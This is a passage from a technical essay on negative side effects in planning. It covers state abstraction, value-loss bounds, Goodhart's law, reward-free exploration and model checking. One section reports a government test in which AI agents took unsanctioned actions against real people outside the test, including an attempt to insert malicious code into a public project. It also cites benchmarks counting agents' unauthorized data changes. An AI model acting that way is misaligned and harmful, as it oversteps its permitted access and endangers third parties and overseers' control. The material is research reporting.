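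If the feature is in neither the ground model nor $R$, no such check is possible. The theorems hold for every ground state, but no ground state includes the condition of the floor. Abel calls the detailed model the "environmental MDP" and describes value loss in terms of global optimality, a stronger standard than two others used for agents that divide a task into subtasks. "Global" here refers to all the policies in that MDP. The theorem compares two models and does not test either against the world, so a planner who keeps every ground state gets a bound of zero even if the ground model describes the office poorly.

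The difference between the two uncovered cases also matters to someone trying to repair the objective. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) studied a simulated robot that pushes a box across a grid. Pushing the box over certain surfaces has a penalty that the robot does not know at first. In their main experiments, the robot's state includes the surface type, so the robot can learn from feedback which surfaces to avoid. They then removed the surface type from the state because it is unrelated to the robot's task. The robot now received conflicting feedback, because people object to pushing the box across a rug but not across bare floor, and the robot could not tell the two apart. It learned the penalties less well and was less able to avoid the damage.

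### Is only the objective at fault?

The main objection from defenders of simplified models is that simplification is not to blame for neglecting a concern that nobody wrote down. This is correct for the muddy wheels. The optimal 64-state policy and the eight-state policy take the same action at the shop, and the damage is $18.9h$ under both, so better planning would not have reduced it. In other problems, better planning on the wrong objective can increase the damage if neglecting an omitted feature frees resources for the rewarded ones.

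But two plans can be close to each other on $R$ and far apart on $U$. In the rainy office, the eight-state plan sends the robot out without the umbrella, at a loss of 3.1. Suppose now that water dripping from a wet robot ruins the floor. The reward table still omits the floor but gives a small reward for staying dry, so the optimal 64-state policy fetches the umbrella. This keeps the robot dry and protects the floor as a side effect. Under the eight-state plan, the robot nearly always comes back wet. With the published probabilities, the damage is about $16.9h$, or 1,690 at $h = 100$, while the bound is still 3.8.

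Adding the floor to the objective would also have prevented this, but both plans have the same objective, so the abstraction accounts for the whole difference between them. The small reward for dryness happened to protect something more valuable, and the planner dropped that reward because it was small.

Simplification can also create a new danger. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) examines planners that keep all the states but ignore some possible outcomes of each action, for example by keeping only the most likely one. If an ignored outcome occurs, the agent may reach a state it has no plan for and have to stop to make a new one. An agent that planned with the full model never has to do this.

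In their example, a robot is on a pavement next to a street. It slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. A model that keeps only the most likely outcome leaves out sliding at both speeds, so slowing down has no safety benefit in the model. The robot may then move at high speed and slide five times as often as it would at low speed, and when it slides, it has to replan while standing in traffic.

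Saisubramanian and Zilberstein respond by using the full set of outcomes in states from which the agent is fairly likely to reach a dangerous place, and a single outcome everywhere else. In tests on electric car charging, a racetrack and sailing, they report that this greatly reduced replanning in unsafe states without affecting computing time. A person has to describe which states are unsafe for replanning, so the method addresses harm caused by reducing the model but does not cover dangers that nobody has described.

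### When the penalty is known but the rug is not visible

Abstraction can still cause harm after the designer has corrected the objective. Suppose a robot has to take a box across a room. The corrected objective assigns a penalty of 1 to the short route, 3 to the long route, and another 10 to dirtying a rug, which lies on the short route in some rooms. But the robot's abstract model treats rooms with and without a rug as the same, so the robot has to follow the same route in both.

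If half the rooms have a rug, the short route costs $1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6$ on average. The best abstract policy therefore always takes the long route, which costs 3. A robot that could detect rugs would take the short route in rooms without one and the long route in the rest, at an average cost of 2.

| Share of rooms with a rug | Short route | Long route | Best abstract policy | Best ground policy |
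|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 in 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 |

When half the rooms have rugs, merging makes the robot take unnecessary detours. When only one room in ten has a rug, the best abstract policy is to always take the short route and dirty every rug in the way, even though avoiding each one would cost only 2 more. No change to the penalty makes the robot avoid rugs and still take the short route in rooms without them. A higher penalty sends it the long way round in every room.

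Saisubramanian and colleagues mention that their methods can handle a model state that represents several real situations, if the robot uses the expected penalty. The table shows the drawback of doing this. The same problem arises in their driving example. Driving fast has a cost of 1 per step and driving slowly has a cost of 2, while driving fast through a puddle has a penalty of 10 if pedestrians are nearby and 5 otherwise. In one version, the car learns penalties from its speed alone, with no information about puddles or pedestrians. With a single penalty for driving fast, the car drives slowly even on dry, empty streets if the penalty is above 1, and can splash pedestrians if it is below 1.

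A designer can add a line to the reward table and apply the same theorem again, but this works only if the ground model includes the rug. In that case, the reward for taking the short route now differs by 10 between rooms with and without a rug. The bound for a model that merges these rooms therefore rises, which gives a planner who checks it a reason to separate them. The planner has to rebuild the abstraction after every such correction, because the old one may have merged states that the new line distinguishes.

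If the ground model leaves out rugs, the designer can only enter the average penalty. With rugs in half the rooms, the best policy in that model is to take the long route, at a cost of 3. An abstract model that recommends the same route has zero value loss, and the theorem can correctly guarantee this, even though a robot that could see the rugs would do the job at a cost of 2.

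## How large the damage can be

To cap the loss under $U$, a designer needs a limit on how much loss omitted damage can cause per step. Researchers disagree widely about how large that limit is. Some argue that an agent optimizing only part of what people care about will drive the rest to extremes. Others expect most side effects to be mild or moderate, like a dirty rug or a bumpy ride. The disagreement matters a lot if, as *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* argues, designers can hardly avoid leaving things out of a reward function.

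### Attributes that compete for the same resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the pessimistic case in a general model. A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, one for each attribute a person cares about. The person's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. The constraint $C(s) \le 0$ determines which states are possible. $C$ is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so improving one attribute leaves less room to improve the others. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$.

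The agent's stated objective rises with $J$ of the attributes and does not depend on the others. The agent changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and eventually brings the objective arbitrarily close to its highest possible value. The model includes no further assumption about how the agent does this.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state (Theorem 1). Suppose one were still above its floor. Lowering it a little would free room under the constraint, which the agent could use to raise a rewarded attribute. The new state would be possible and would score higher on the stated objective, so the agent would not have finished optimizing.

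The paper calls this unsurprising and says the final state need not be bad. Suppose there are two attributes, and the utility and the constraint are each the sum of the two. The agent then gains in one attribute exactly what it gives up in the other, so the person's utility stays the same however far the agent goes.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the person does lose:

1. If the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than any level of utility one cares to name. (Formally, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set for every $u$.) The additive example fails this condition, because the agent can trade one attribute for the other forever at the same total.
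2. At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

When the first condition holds, for any level of utility $u$, there is a floor low enough that full optimization leaves the person at $u$ or below. This is true for any attributes the designer put into the objective and any method the agent uses. If the first condition fails, an agent can fully optimize at least one incomplete objective while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

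The first condition is plausible where returns steadily diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from raising it, divided by the amount of the limited resource that the increase uses. They prove that, given two technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. An agent that keeps improving the same few attributes then produces less utility for the person with each additional unit of the resource.

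### An example with two attributes

Suppose the constraint is $e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} \le 2$, the full evaluation is $s_1 + s_2$, and the stated objective is $s_1$ alone. The world starts at $(0, 0)$, which uses the whole resource. This is the best state for the person, because $e^{s_1}$ and $e^{s_2}$ are positive and sum to at most 2, so their product $e^{s_1 + s_2}$ is at most 1 and $s_1 + s_2$ cannot exceed zero.

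The first condition of Theorem 2 holds here. Neither attribute can exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so if their total is at least $u$, neither can be below $u - \ln 2$. The agent can therefore gain at most 0.69 on its objective, while $s_2$ falls to whatever lower bound exists.

| Omitted attribute $s_2$ | Stated objective $s_1$ | Full evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.490 | −0.51 |
| −2 | 0.623 | −1.38 |
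| −5 | 0.690 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0.693 | −9.31 |

Pushing $s_2$ from −5 to −10 adds about 0.003 to the stated objective and leaves the person worse off by 5. The two plans differ on $R$ by less than half a percent of the possible gain, but the plan with $s_2 = -10$ is more than twice as bad on $U$.

A guarantee of near-optimal behaviour is harmful in this example. Suppose a theorem ensures that the plan scores within $B$ of the best possible 0.69. Then $s_1$ is at least $\ln 2 - B$, and the constraint forces $s_2$ down to at most $\ln(2 - 2e^{-B})$. If the floor is far enough below the values in the table, the guarantee implies a minimum amount of damage:

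| Value loss at most | $s_2$ at most | Full evaluation at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.66 | −0.26 |
| 0.1 | −1.66 | −1.07 |
| 0.01 | −3.92 | −3.23 |
| 0.003 | −5.12 | −4.43 |

These are the best outcomes compatible with each guarantee. If a planner uses more computing time to reduce the bound from 0.1 to 0.003, the person's smallest possible loss relative to the starting point rises from 1.07 to 4.43. In the muddy floor example, tightening the bound did not change the damage. Here it raises the minimum damage because the two attributes share a resource, and a tighter bound rules out the plans that would have left some of that resource for the omitted attribute.

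### The recommender example

The loss is much smaller in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example. A content recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, partly because community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

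Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100 and total utility is 16. As the system raises the two rewarded attributes at the expense of the other two, utility rises at first and can reach its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. If the objective is the sum of revenue and engagement, the system continues until those two are at $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$ and the other two are at zero. Total utility is then 14.1, which is 5.9 below the maximum and 1.9 below the start.

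The paper explains the decline by saying that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but a sum of squares does not rise with every attribute, because it falls as a negative attribute increases toward zero. Pushing diversity from 0 to −1 would use up attention instead of freeing it, so the system gains nothing by doing so. Total utility ends at 14.1 however low the floors are, whereas under Theorem 2 low enough floors would bring it below any level. Setting all the floors at zero repairs the assumption, but the second condition then fails for every level of utility below 14.1, and the loss is still 5.9.

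The paper contains an example in which optimizing half of the attributes that matter loses less than a third of the achievable utility. The exponential constraint produced unlimited damage because lowering $s_2$ always frees a little more of the resource. Which case is more realistic depends on the attribute. Diversity has a natural zero, when every user sees the same content, but it is less clear that community well-being has one.

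### Small errors in the reward

An objective that is only slightly wrong can also lead to the worst possible outcome. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies designers who reward something that is valuable only for what it leads to. In its three-state example, the agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, which it can leave only with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state.

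With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves on has an average true score of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the stated objective gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's, because it is a step towards the goal. On this objective the agent earns 5 per step by staying in the intermediate state and about 1.03 by moving on. It therefore stays, and its true score is −1 at every step, the lowest average any policy can have.

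The authors prove that any fixed degree of this confusion, however slight, has the same result once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. Two properties of the environment make this possible. The agent cannot often visit the states with high rewards, but it can often visit stepping stones on the way to them, which are themselves worse than average. The authors expect the problem in more complex settings too, but their theorem covers only this example.

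The shared resource here is time, since any step spent in the intermediate state is not spent moving toward the goal. The result also depends on the true score having a minimum of −1. How bad a score of −1 is depends on what the intermediate state represents.

### The view that most side effects are mild

The researchers who collected the cases of the robot vacuum cleaners and the puddle have a less alarming picture in mind. Saisubramanian (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, classifies side effects by seven properties:

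| Property | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the effect is, from a nuisance to a threat to safety |
| Frequency | How often it happens |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo it |
| Avoidability | Whether the agent could do its task without causing it |
| Stochasticity | Whether it always follows from the action or only sometimes |
| Observability | How much of it is visible, if any |
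| Exclusivity | Whether it stops the agent from finishing its task |

Several of these factors directly affect the loss under $U$. With a discount factor of 0.95, a permanent stain that causes a loss of $h$ per step causes a total loss of $20h$, while a stain removed after one step causes a loss of only $h$. Reversible damage can be just as bad if it happens often enough. A robot that makes a new stain at every step, each removed one step later, also causes a total loss of $20h$.

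In their earlier paper, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar conjecture, without giving a count, that many side effects are too serious to ignore but not serious enough to require taking a system out of service. In their later work, Saisubramanian and colleagues focus on effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, and they assume that these effects do not stop the agent from completing its task. This choice of focus does not show that other kinds are rare. They also let the penalty for an effect depend on the user's tolerance, so the same puddle may carry a larger penalty for one passenger than for another.

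Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein surveyed people about such effects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. According to Saisubramanian, 500 people completed a preliminary questionnaire, and the researchers invited 300 of them to two surveys. One was about a robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The other was about a driverless car that drives fast through potholes or brakes sharply at stop signs. Each survey produced 183 valid responses.

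*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) reports that about 77% of participants would tolerate the household robot's side effect. Tolerance depended on severity, and participants would accept mild to moderate effects but wanted as few as possible. They were generally willing to accept worse task performance, such as a longer route, in exchange for fewer side effects, and more so for the car than for the robot. They were also willing to help, for example by giving feedback.

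The survey supports the claim that people can live with a wet wall or a bumpy ride. It provides little evidence of how severe side effects usually are, because the researchers deliberately chose ones that do not threaten safety. The respondents were also potential users, whose answers may not reflect the views of other people affected, such as a pedestrian splashed when a car drives through a puddle.

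Field reports could help here. One public collection, Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, records the setting, place and date of each incident and describes the effect. Such a collection shows which kinds of damage occur, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many hours similar machines ran without incident. Severe damage is more likely to be reported than minor damage, such as a scuffed skirting board, and cases that nobody traced to the machine will be missing.

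### When optimizing an incomplete objective is harmless

The milder view also has mathematical support from work on Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens in small MDPs such as grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in various proportions to get stated objectives that were wrong to different degrees. Then they optimized each objective with increasing strength and measured the true reward.

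Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so further optimizing the wrong objective usually did not reduce the true reward. That percentage depends on how the rewards were generated, and random mixtures may not resemble the objectives that designers write. The scores were also rescaled so that the true reward of every policy lay between 0 and 1, which removes any information about how large the damage was in absolute terms.

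The explanation is geometric. One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its score on any reward function is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. An agent that improves its stated objective by the steepest route moves in a straight line until it hits a face, and then has to turn and continue along it. If the true reward points in a slightly different direction, the new route may reduce the true reward. With each turn, the agent gains less on the stated objective per unit of distance, and the risk of this grows.

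The authors turn this into a test. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle by which the stated objective $R$ might differ in direction from the true one. A change from one policy to another is safe for every true reward within that angle if

$$\frac{\text{gain on the stated objective}}{\text{distance between the policies}} \;\ge\; \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

Here the distance is between the two sets of frequencies, and $\lVert R \rVert$ is the length of the reward vector after removing any part that no policy can affect. If the inequality fails, the new policy is worse under some possible true reward.

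The same algebra works for the two-attribute example because both scores are linear in $s_1$ and $s_2$. The stated objective points along $s_1$ and the full evaluation points halfway between $s_1$ and $s_2$, so the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 0.71. Moving from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.49, -1)$ gains 0.49 over a distance of 1.11, a ratio of 0.44, so the test rejects the move. It also rejects every other possible move from the start that raises $s_1$. An agent using the test would stay at $(0, 0)$, the best state for the person.

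In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, stopping according to this test always prevented the drop. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the test stops early enough to be safe for every reward function within the angle, and most of those would have continued to improve. If the true angle is larger than the designer assumed, the test may not prevent the drop. For omitted damage, the angle depends on $h$, since $U = R - hH$ points further towards avoiding the damage as $h$ grows. To choose $\theta$, the designer therefore needs some idea of how bad the unknown damage might be.

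Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the stated score as the true goal plus an error. They model optimization as keeping only the options whose stated score exceeds a threshold $m$, then raising $m$. In the "benign" case, the score becomes less and less informative about the goal among the remaining options, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the "weak" case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the "strong" case, it falls to its minimum. In a fourth case, the score remains informative and the goal rises to its maximum.

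They prove that the outcome is benign if the goal and the error follow a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error. For omitted damage, this result has a simple meaning. Write $D$ for the damage, so that $R = U + D$, and let $\beta$ be the average extra damage that comes with one extra point of $R$. For a high threshold, the expected full evaluation is then roughly

$$(1 - \beta)\,m$$

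If the damage is unrelated to the task, $\beta$ is zero and optimizing harder does not increase the damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi's condition amounts to $\beta < 1/2$, but the full evaluation continues to rise for any $\beta$ below 1. Above 1, it falls without limit. This makes precise the claim that omitted effects are harmless when they are mostly unrelated to the task. But $\beta$ doubles when the damage is twice as bad, so a weak link to the task is reassuring only if the damage is not too severe.

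In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the strong case, extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Keeping only the options with very high stated scores then mostly selects for large errors, and the goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value. They note that the distribution of the stated scores seems to determine which case applies, and they call for measurements of how common extreme values are in practice.

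### Agents that complete tasks and cause harm

Some recent tests measure success and harm separately, so they can show whether an agent that does its task well also tends to avoid unrequested harm. They test agents built on language models, which do not plan on an abstract model of an MDP. No value-loss bound applies to these agents, and the results apply to planners only by analogy.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents with two checks for each task, one for completing it and one for a particular harmful outcome. Its harmful success rate is the share of all tasks in which the agent succeeds and causes the harm. Another measure is the share of successful tasks in which the agent causes the harm. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks and causes harm in 20 of those 50. Its harmful success rate is 20%, but 40% of its successes are harmful. The paper reports that high task accuracy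 does not rule out substantial harmful success, even though the tested agents were considered stronger than the models used to build the benchmark.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) has agents carry out office tasks and counts the unauthorized changes they make to stored data. Several models complete most of the tasks but differ sharply in how often they make such changes, so a buyer who compared only success rates would miss the difference. Some of these violations may be harmless, because the benchmark authorizes only actions that follow from the explicit instructions or a small mechanical extension of them, and a thoughtful human assistant might sometimes do more.

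The harms in *SEAM* (2026) are more serious than a dirty rug. They involve allergies, medication interactions, pregnancy and the safety of children, though all the people in the benchmark are fictitious. The instructions are harmless, and an agent can recognize the danger only by combining two facts that are harmless on their own. The hazards were chosen to be ones that a careful human assistant would notice. *SEAM* does not compare its overall rates of harmful actions with those of other benchmarks, because the categories of harm differ.

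These benchmarks deliberately contain opportunities for harm, so their rates do not apply to ordinary use. They are better evidence that success and harm can vary separately than they are of how often either occurs.

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported the results of running one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with seven models (Shivam, 2026, *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*). In 10 of the runs, or about 8%, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it.

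The institute had given the agents live internet access and switched off safeguards against cyber misuse. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, adds that there were few events, that the tasks were nearly impossible and that the institute does not believe any real-world harm resulted. These events can be used to support both views of side effects. The outcome was mild, but the agents attempted something much worse, and in the most serious case the damage was small because a person outside the test stopped it.

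### Shared resources, floors and the strength of optimization

Suppose first that we change only one assumption in the two-attribute example, so that the attributes no longer share a resource. Then $s_1$ can rise to 0.69 and $s_2$ can take any value up to zero, so the agent can reach its maximum without lowering $s_2$. Nothing in its objective protects $s_2$, so the final value of $s_2$ depends on how the agent breaks ties, but optimizing harder does not create pressure to lower it.

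If the attributes share the resource but $s_2$ has a floor of −1, full optimization leaves the person only 0.51 worse off. If the floor is −10, the agent's same method and stated objective leave the person 9.31 worse off.

How hard the agent optimizes matters most when the floor is low. If the agent stops halfway to its maximum, at $s_1 \approx 0.35$, and wastes nothing, the person loses only 0.19. When the floor is −10, the second half of the gain on the stated objective accounts for the remaining 9.12 of the loss. Pessimists tend to be thinking of this second half, whereas the people in the survey were judging a robot that sprays some water on a wall. A warning about agents that optimize to the limit and a report that today's side effects are tolerable can therefore both be correct.

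Severe damage can occur without a resource conflict, though. The coffee robot saves a single step, worth 0.70 on its objective, by not wiping its wheels, and a moderately good planner would drive across the floor just as the best one does. The severity of the damage depends on the floor. A designer who believes that side effects will be mild has to support that belief with facts about the robot and its surroundings, such as how heavy the robot is, what it can reach and whether anyone can repair what it breaks.

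## Asking the abstraction to preserve more

A designer who does not know how bad the damage left out of the abstract model could get might instead use an abstraction that preserves more of the ground model. The bounds so far limit the loss on only one objective. A stronger abstraction might keep enough detail to yield good plans for many objectives, including some that nobody has written down yet, or it might support a proof that a certain kind of damage never happens.

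### One model for many objectives

The coffee robot's eight-state model is already better than its value-loss bound suggests. Its transition probabilities are exact whatever the reward table contains. The user might instead want the robot to wait at the shop or hold on to the coffee. If the new reward depends only on the model's three features, the model still predicts the value of each of its policies exactly, and its best policy is optimal in all 64 ground states.

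A designer can use this to prepare for objectives that are still incomplete. For the robot with muddy wheels, the abstract model can keep the wheels and the floor along with the original three features. It then has 32 states, and its transitions are still exact. The designer can build this model without knowing how bad a ruined floor is. Once somebody supplies the figure $h$, the planner subtracts it from the reward and solves the same 32 states again. Only the reward for staying dry is still approximate, so the loss under $U$ is at most 3.8 for every value of $h$.

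The designer therefore has to name the floor in advance but can set the penalty for damaging it later, which is an improvement. Someone still has to set that penalty, because if the planner keeps using the old reward table with the 32-state model, the robot goes straight across the floor and the damage is $18.9h$ as before. The model is guaranteed to contain a good plan for each objective, but the robot follows the right plan only if the planner has the right objective.

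### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

Exact agreement is rare, so suppose the abstract model's transition probabilities are slightly wrong. For each ground state and action, sum the absolute errors in the probabilities of reaching each abstract state, and let $\eta$ be the largest sum. Let $\rho$ be the range of the reward, which may be any function of the abstract states.

Let $E$ be the largest error in the model's value for a given policy. One step ahead, the model has moved at most $\eta/2$ of the probability to the wrong abstract states. The values of any two abstract states differ by at most $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, so this costs at most $\eta\rho/(2(1-\gamma))$. The errors in the values of the next states add at most $E$. Discounting both by one step gives

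$$E \;\le\; \gamma E + \frac{\gamma\,\eta\,\rho}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\eta\,\rho}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The same argument works for the best achievable value, so, as in the earlier proofs, the loss is at most twice this error:

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\eta\,\rho}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Ravindran and Barto's bound reduces to the same expression when the rewards match perfectly. Because $\eta$ does not depend on the reward, a planner can compute it once, and the bound then covers every reward function with range $\rho$ on the abstract states. The bound on $E$ also holds for every policy on those states, so a designer can use the small model to estimate how often a given plan ruins the floor.

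With $\gamma = 0.95$ the cap on the loss is $380\,\eta\rho$:

| Total error in the probabilities ($\eta$) | Cap if rewards range over 1 | Cap if rewards range over 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.38 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 380 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 3,800 |

The largest possible losses are 20 and 2,000, so the last row is uninformative. If the transitions are exact, the severity of the damage doesn't affect the cap. Otherwise the cap grows in proportion to the worst damage the reward might include, so the designer again needs some idea of how bad that damage is.

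### Exploring before anyone has chosen a reward

An agent that has to learn what its actions do faces a similar problem. If it explores to serve one reward, its data may be of little use for another. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, split the work into two phases. The agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and has to compute a good policy from the data it has already collected.

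During exploration, the agent learns policies for reaching each state at each time step, using a reward given only for being in that state at that step. It then collects data by running policies chosen at random from this set and estimates the transition probabilities. The analysis ignores states that no policy can reach often enough to matter.

Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, one such dataset is enough to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best for any number of reward functions. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, the number of episodes grows roughly as

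$$\frac{T^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

leaving out logarithms and a term that matters less when $\epsilon$ is small. They also show that any method needs on the order of $S^2AT^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. With a single known reward, about $SAT^2/\epsilon^2$ is enough, so preparing for every reward costs an extra factor of $S$. For Dearden and Boutilier's larger test problem, that factor is 2,048.

Later work reduced the number of samples needed. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) uses an algorithm that directly reduces the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward. This error plays the role of $E$ above. If the designer can list $N$ candidate reward functions, the extra factor of $S$ is unnecessary. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a method in which the number of samples grows with $\log N$ instead, so going from a thousand candidates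 to a million doubles that part.

These theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1. If a state can be 100 times as bad as this range allows, the designer has to divide all rewards by 100 and ask for an $\epsilon$ that is 100 times smaller, which multiplies the leading term by 10,000. The rare states that the analysis ignores may also matter. Trying to reach every state is acceptable in a simulator but less so in a real office, because an agent that hasn't been told which states are bad will also try to reach the ones with a ruined floor.

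### Why merging always leaves some objective unprotected

No small model works for every objective on the ground model, as a two-state example shows. Suppose an abstraction merges states $x$ and $y$, and the agent stays in whichever state it starts in. The reward depends on both the state and the action, as it does in Jin and colleagues' work. Action $a$ earns 1 in $x$ and 0 in $y$, and action $b$ earns the reverse.

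With $\gamma = 0.95$, the best ground policy is worth 20 in both states. An abstract policy must treat the two states alike. If it chooses $a$ with probability $p$, it is worth $20p$ in $x$ and $20(1-p)$ in $y$, so it loses at least 10 in one of them. If it always takes the same action, it loses all 20 in one state. This happens even if the planner has the exact objective, because the robot cannot tell $x$ from $y$.

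For the coffee robot, $x$ might be a rainy day and $y$ a dry one. The user wants the robot to take the umbrella on rainy days and leave it for a colleague on dry days. The eight-state model leaves out rain, so the robot does the same thing on both days.

The same construction works for any two states that an abstraction merges, with the reward for the right action collected at least once. Only a model that merges nothing can therefore protect every objective on the ground model, and it saves no computing time. (If rewards depend on states alone, a planner can safely merge two states in which every action has exactly the same results.)

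In practice the designer has to choose a class of objectives, and that class can be no better than the list of features used to define it. For each feature on the list, the model also has to include whatever influences it. If wetness is on the list, for example, the model has to include rain and the umbrella too.

Even the full 64-state model does not help the user whose carpet is stained. In these theorems, "every reward function" means every function of the model's states and actions. Those do not include the condition of the floor, so a robot could explore all 64 states thoroughly, spill coffee dozens of times, and collect a dataset with no record of the stains.

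### Proving that something never happens

Engineers who check hardware and software often want a different kind of guarantee, such as that a circuit never gives a wrong answer or that two trains never enter the same section of track. They don't need to assign a numerical penalty to each failure. In model checking, a program tests whether such a statement holds by searching the system's possible states. Large systems have too many states to search, so engineers use simplified models here too.

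In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) set out when a proof about an abstract model also holds for the original system. The abstract model must allow everything the original can do and may allow more, so it is an over-approximation. It must include a move from one abstract state to another whenever some ground state in the first can move to some ground state in the second. It must also include a starting state for every way the original can start.

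Every path through the original system then has a matching path through the abstract model, so if no path in the abstract model reaches a bad state, no path in the original does either. Clarke and colleagues prove that a large class of statements about all paths carries over from the abstract model to the original in this way. The result does not hold for statements that some path exists, because that path may exist only in the abstract model.

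A failed check is inconclusive for the same reason. The bad path may be real, or it may exist only because the model is too coarse. *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* (Grumberg, 2002) describes how to refine a model that is too coarse and repeat the check. An abstraction that preserves every statement in both directions would avoid false alarms, but Clarke and colleagues found that this requirement usually allows very little simplification.

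Models built for value-loss bounds do not generally have this property. In the reduced model of the robot on the pavement, the robot never slides into the street, so a proof of safety in that model would not hold for the real robot. An over-approximation includes the slide at both speeds, so the safety check correctly fails.

If a robot is programmed to always wipe its muddy wheels before it leaves the shop, an engineer can prove that it never brings mud into the office using only its location and the state of its wheels. The proof holds for any weather and any combination of coffee and umbrella. It also shows that $D^{\pi}$ is zero, so the damage is zero whether $h$ is 0.01 or 100, which no value-loss bound for $R$ can guarantee.

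The engineer has to keep the wheels in the model, though, because an abstraction can preserve only properties that its remaining labels can express. In Clarke and colleagues' method, each basic statement gives a variable's abstract value. If the model merges muddy and clean wheels, the closest available statement to "the robot never enters the office with muddy wheels" is "the robot never enters the office," which is false.

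If the proof only limits the probability of ruining the floor to a small $q$, severity matters again. The expected damage is at most $qh/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 for $q = 0.001$ and $h = 100$.

### A correct proof for a useless multiplier

Clarke and colleagues used their method on a processor circuit with more than $10^{1300}$ reachable states. They also used it on a smaller example, a program that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. Checking the program directly was impractical, so they checked the remainders of the result after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. The product of these divisors, 110,880, is more than the number of possible 16-bit results, so the five remainders together determine the answer. The whole verification took slightly less than 30 minutes.

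Clarke and colleagues' specification required the program to eventually finish and then either give the right remainder or report that the result was too large to fit. A program that always reported an overflow would have passed. They noticed this and added two requirements: the program must not report an overflow when both numbers are small enough, and it must report one when they are clearly too large. In a narrow band of cases in between, the new requirements allow the program either to report an overflow or not.

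The first proof was sound, and the model allowed every behaviour it should have, but the specification left out something any user would want. The researchers could spot the gap because they knew exactly what a multiplier is for.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to AI systems that act in the physical world. In its design, a world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a cap on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

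Their case against relying on tests is strong. Testers may miss a dangerous input that an attacker later finds, and a system may behave differently when conditions change. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

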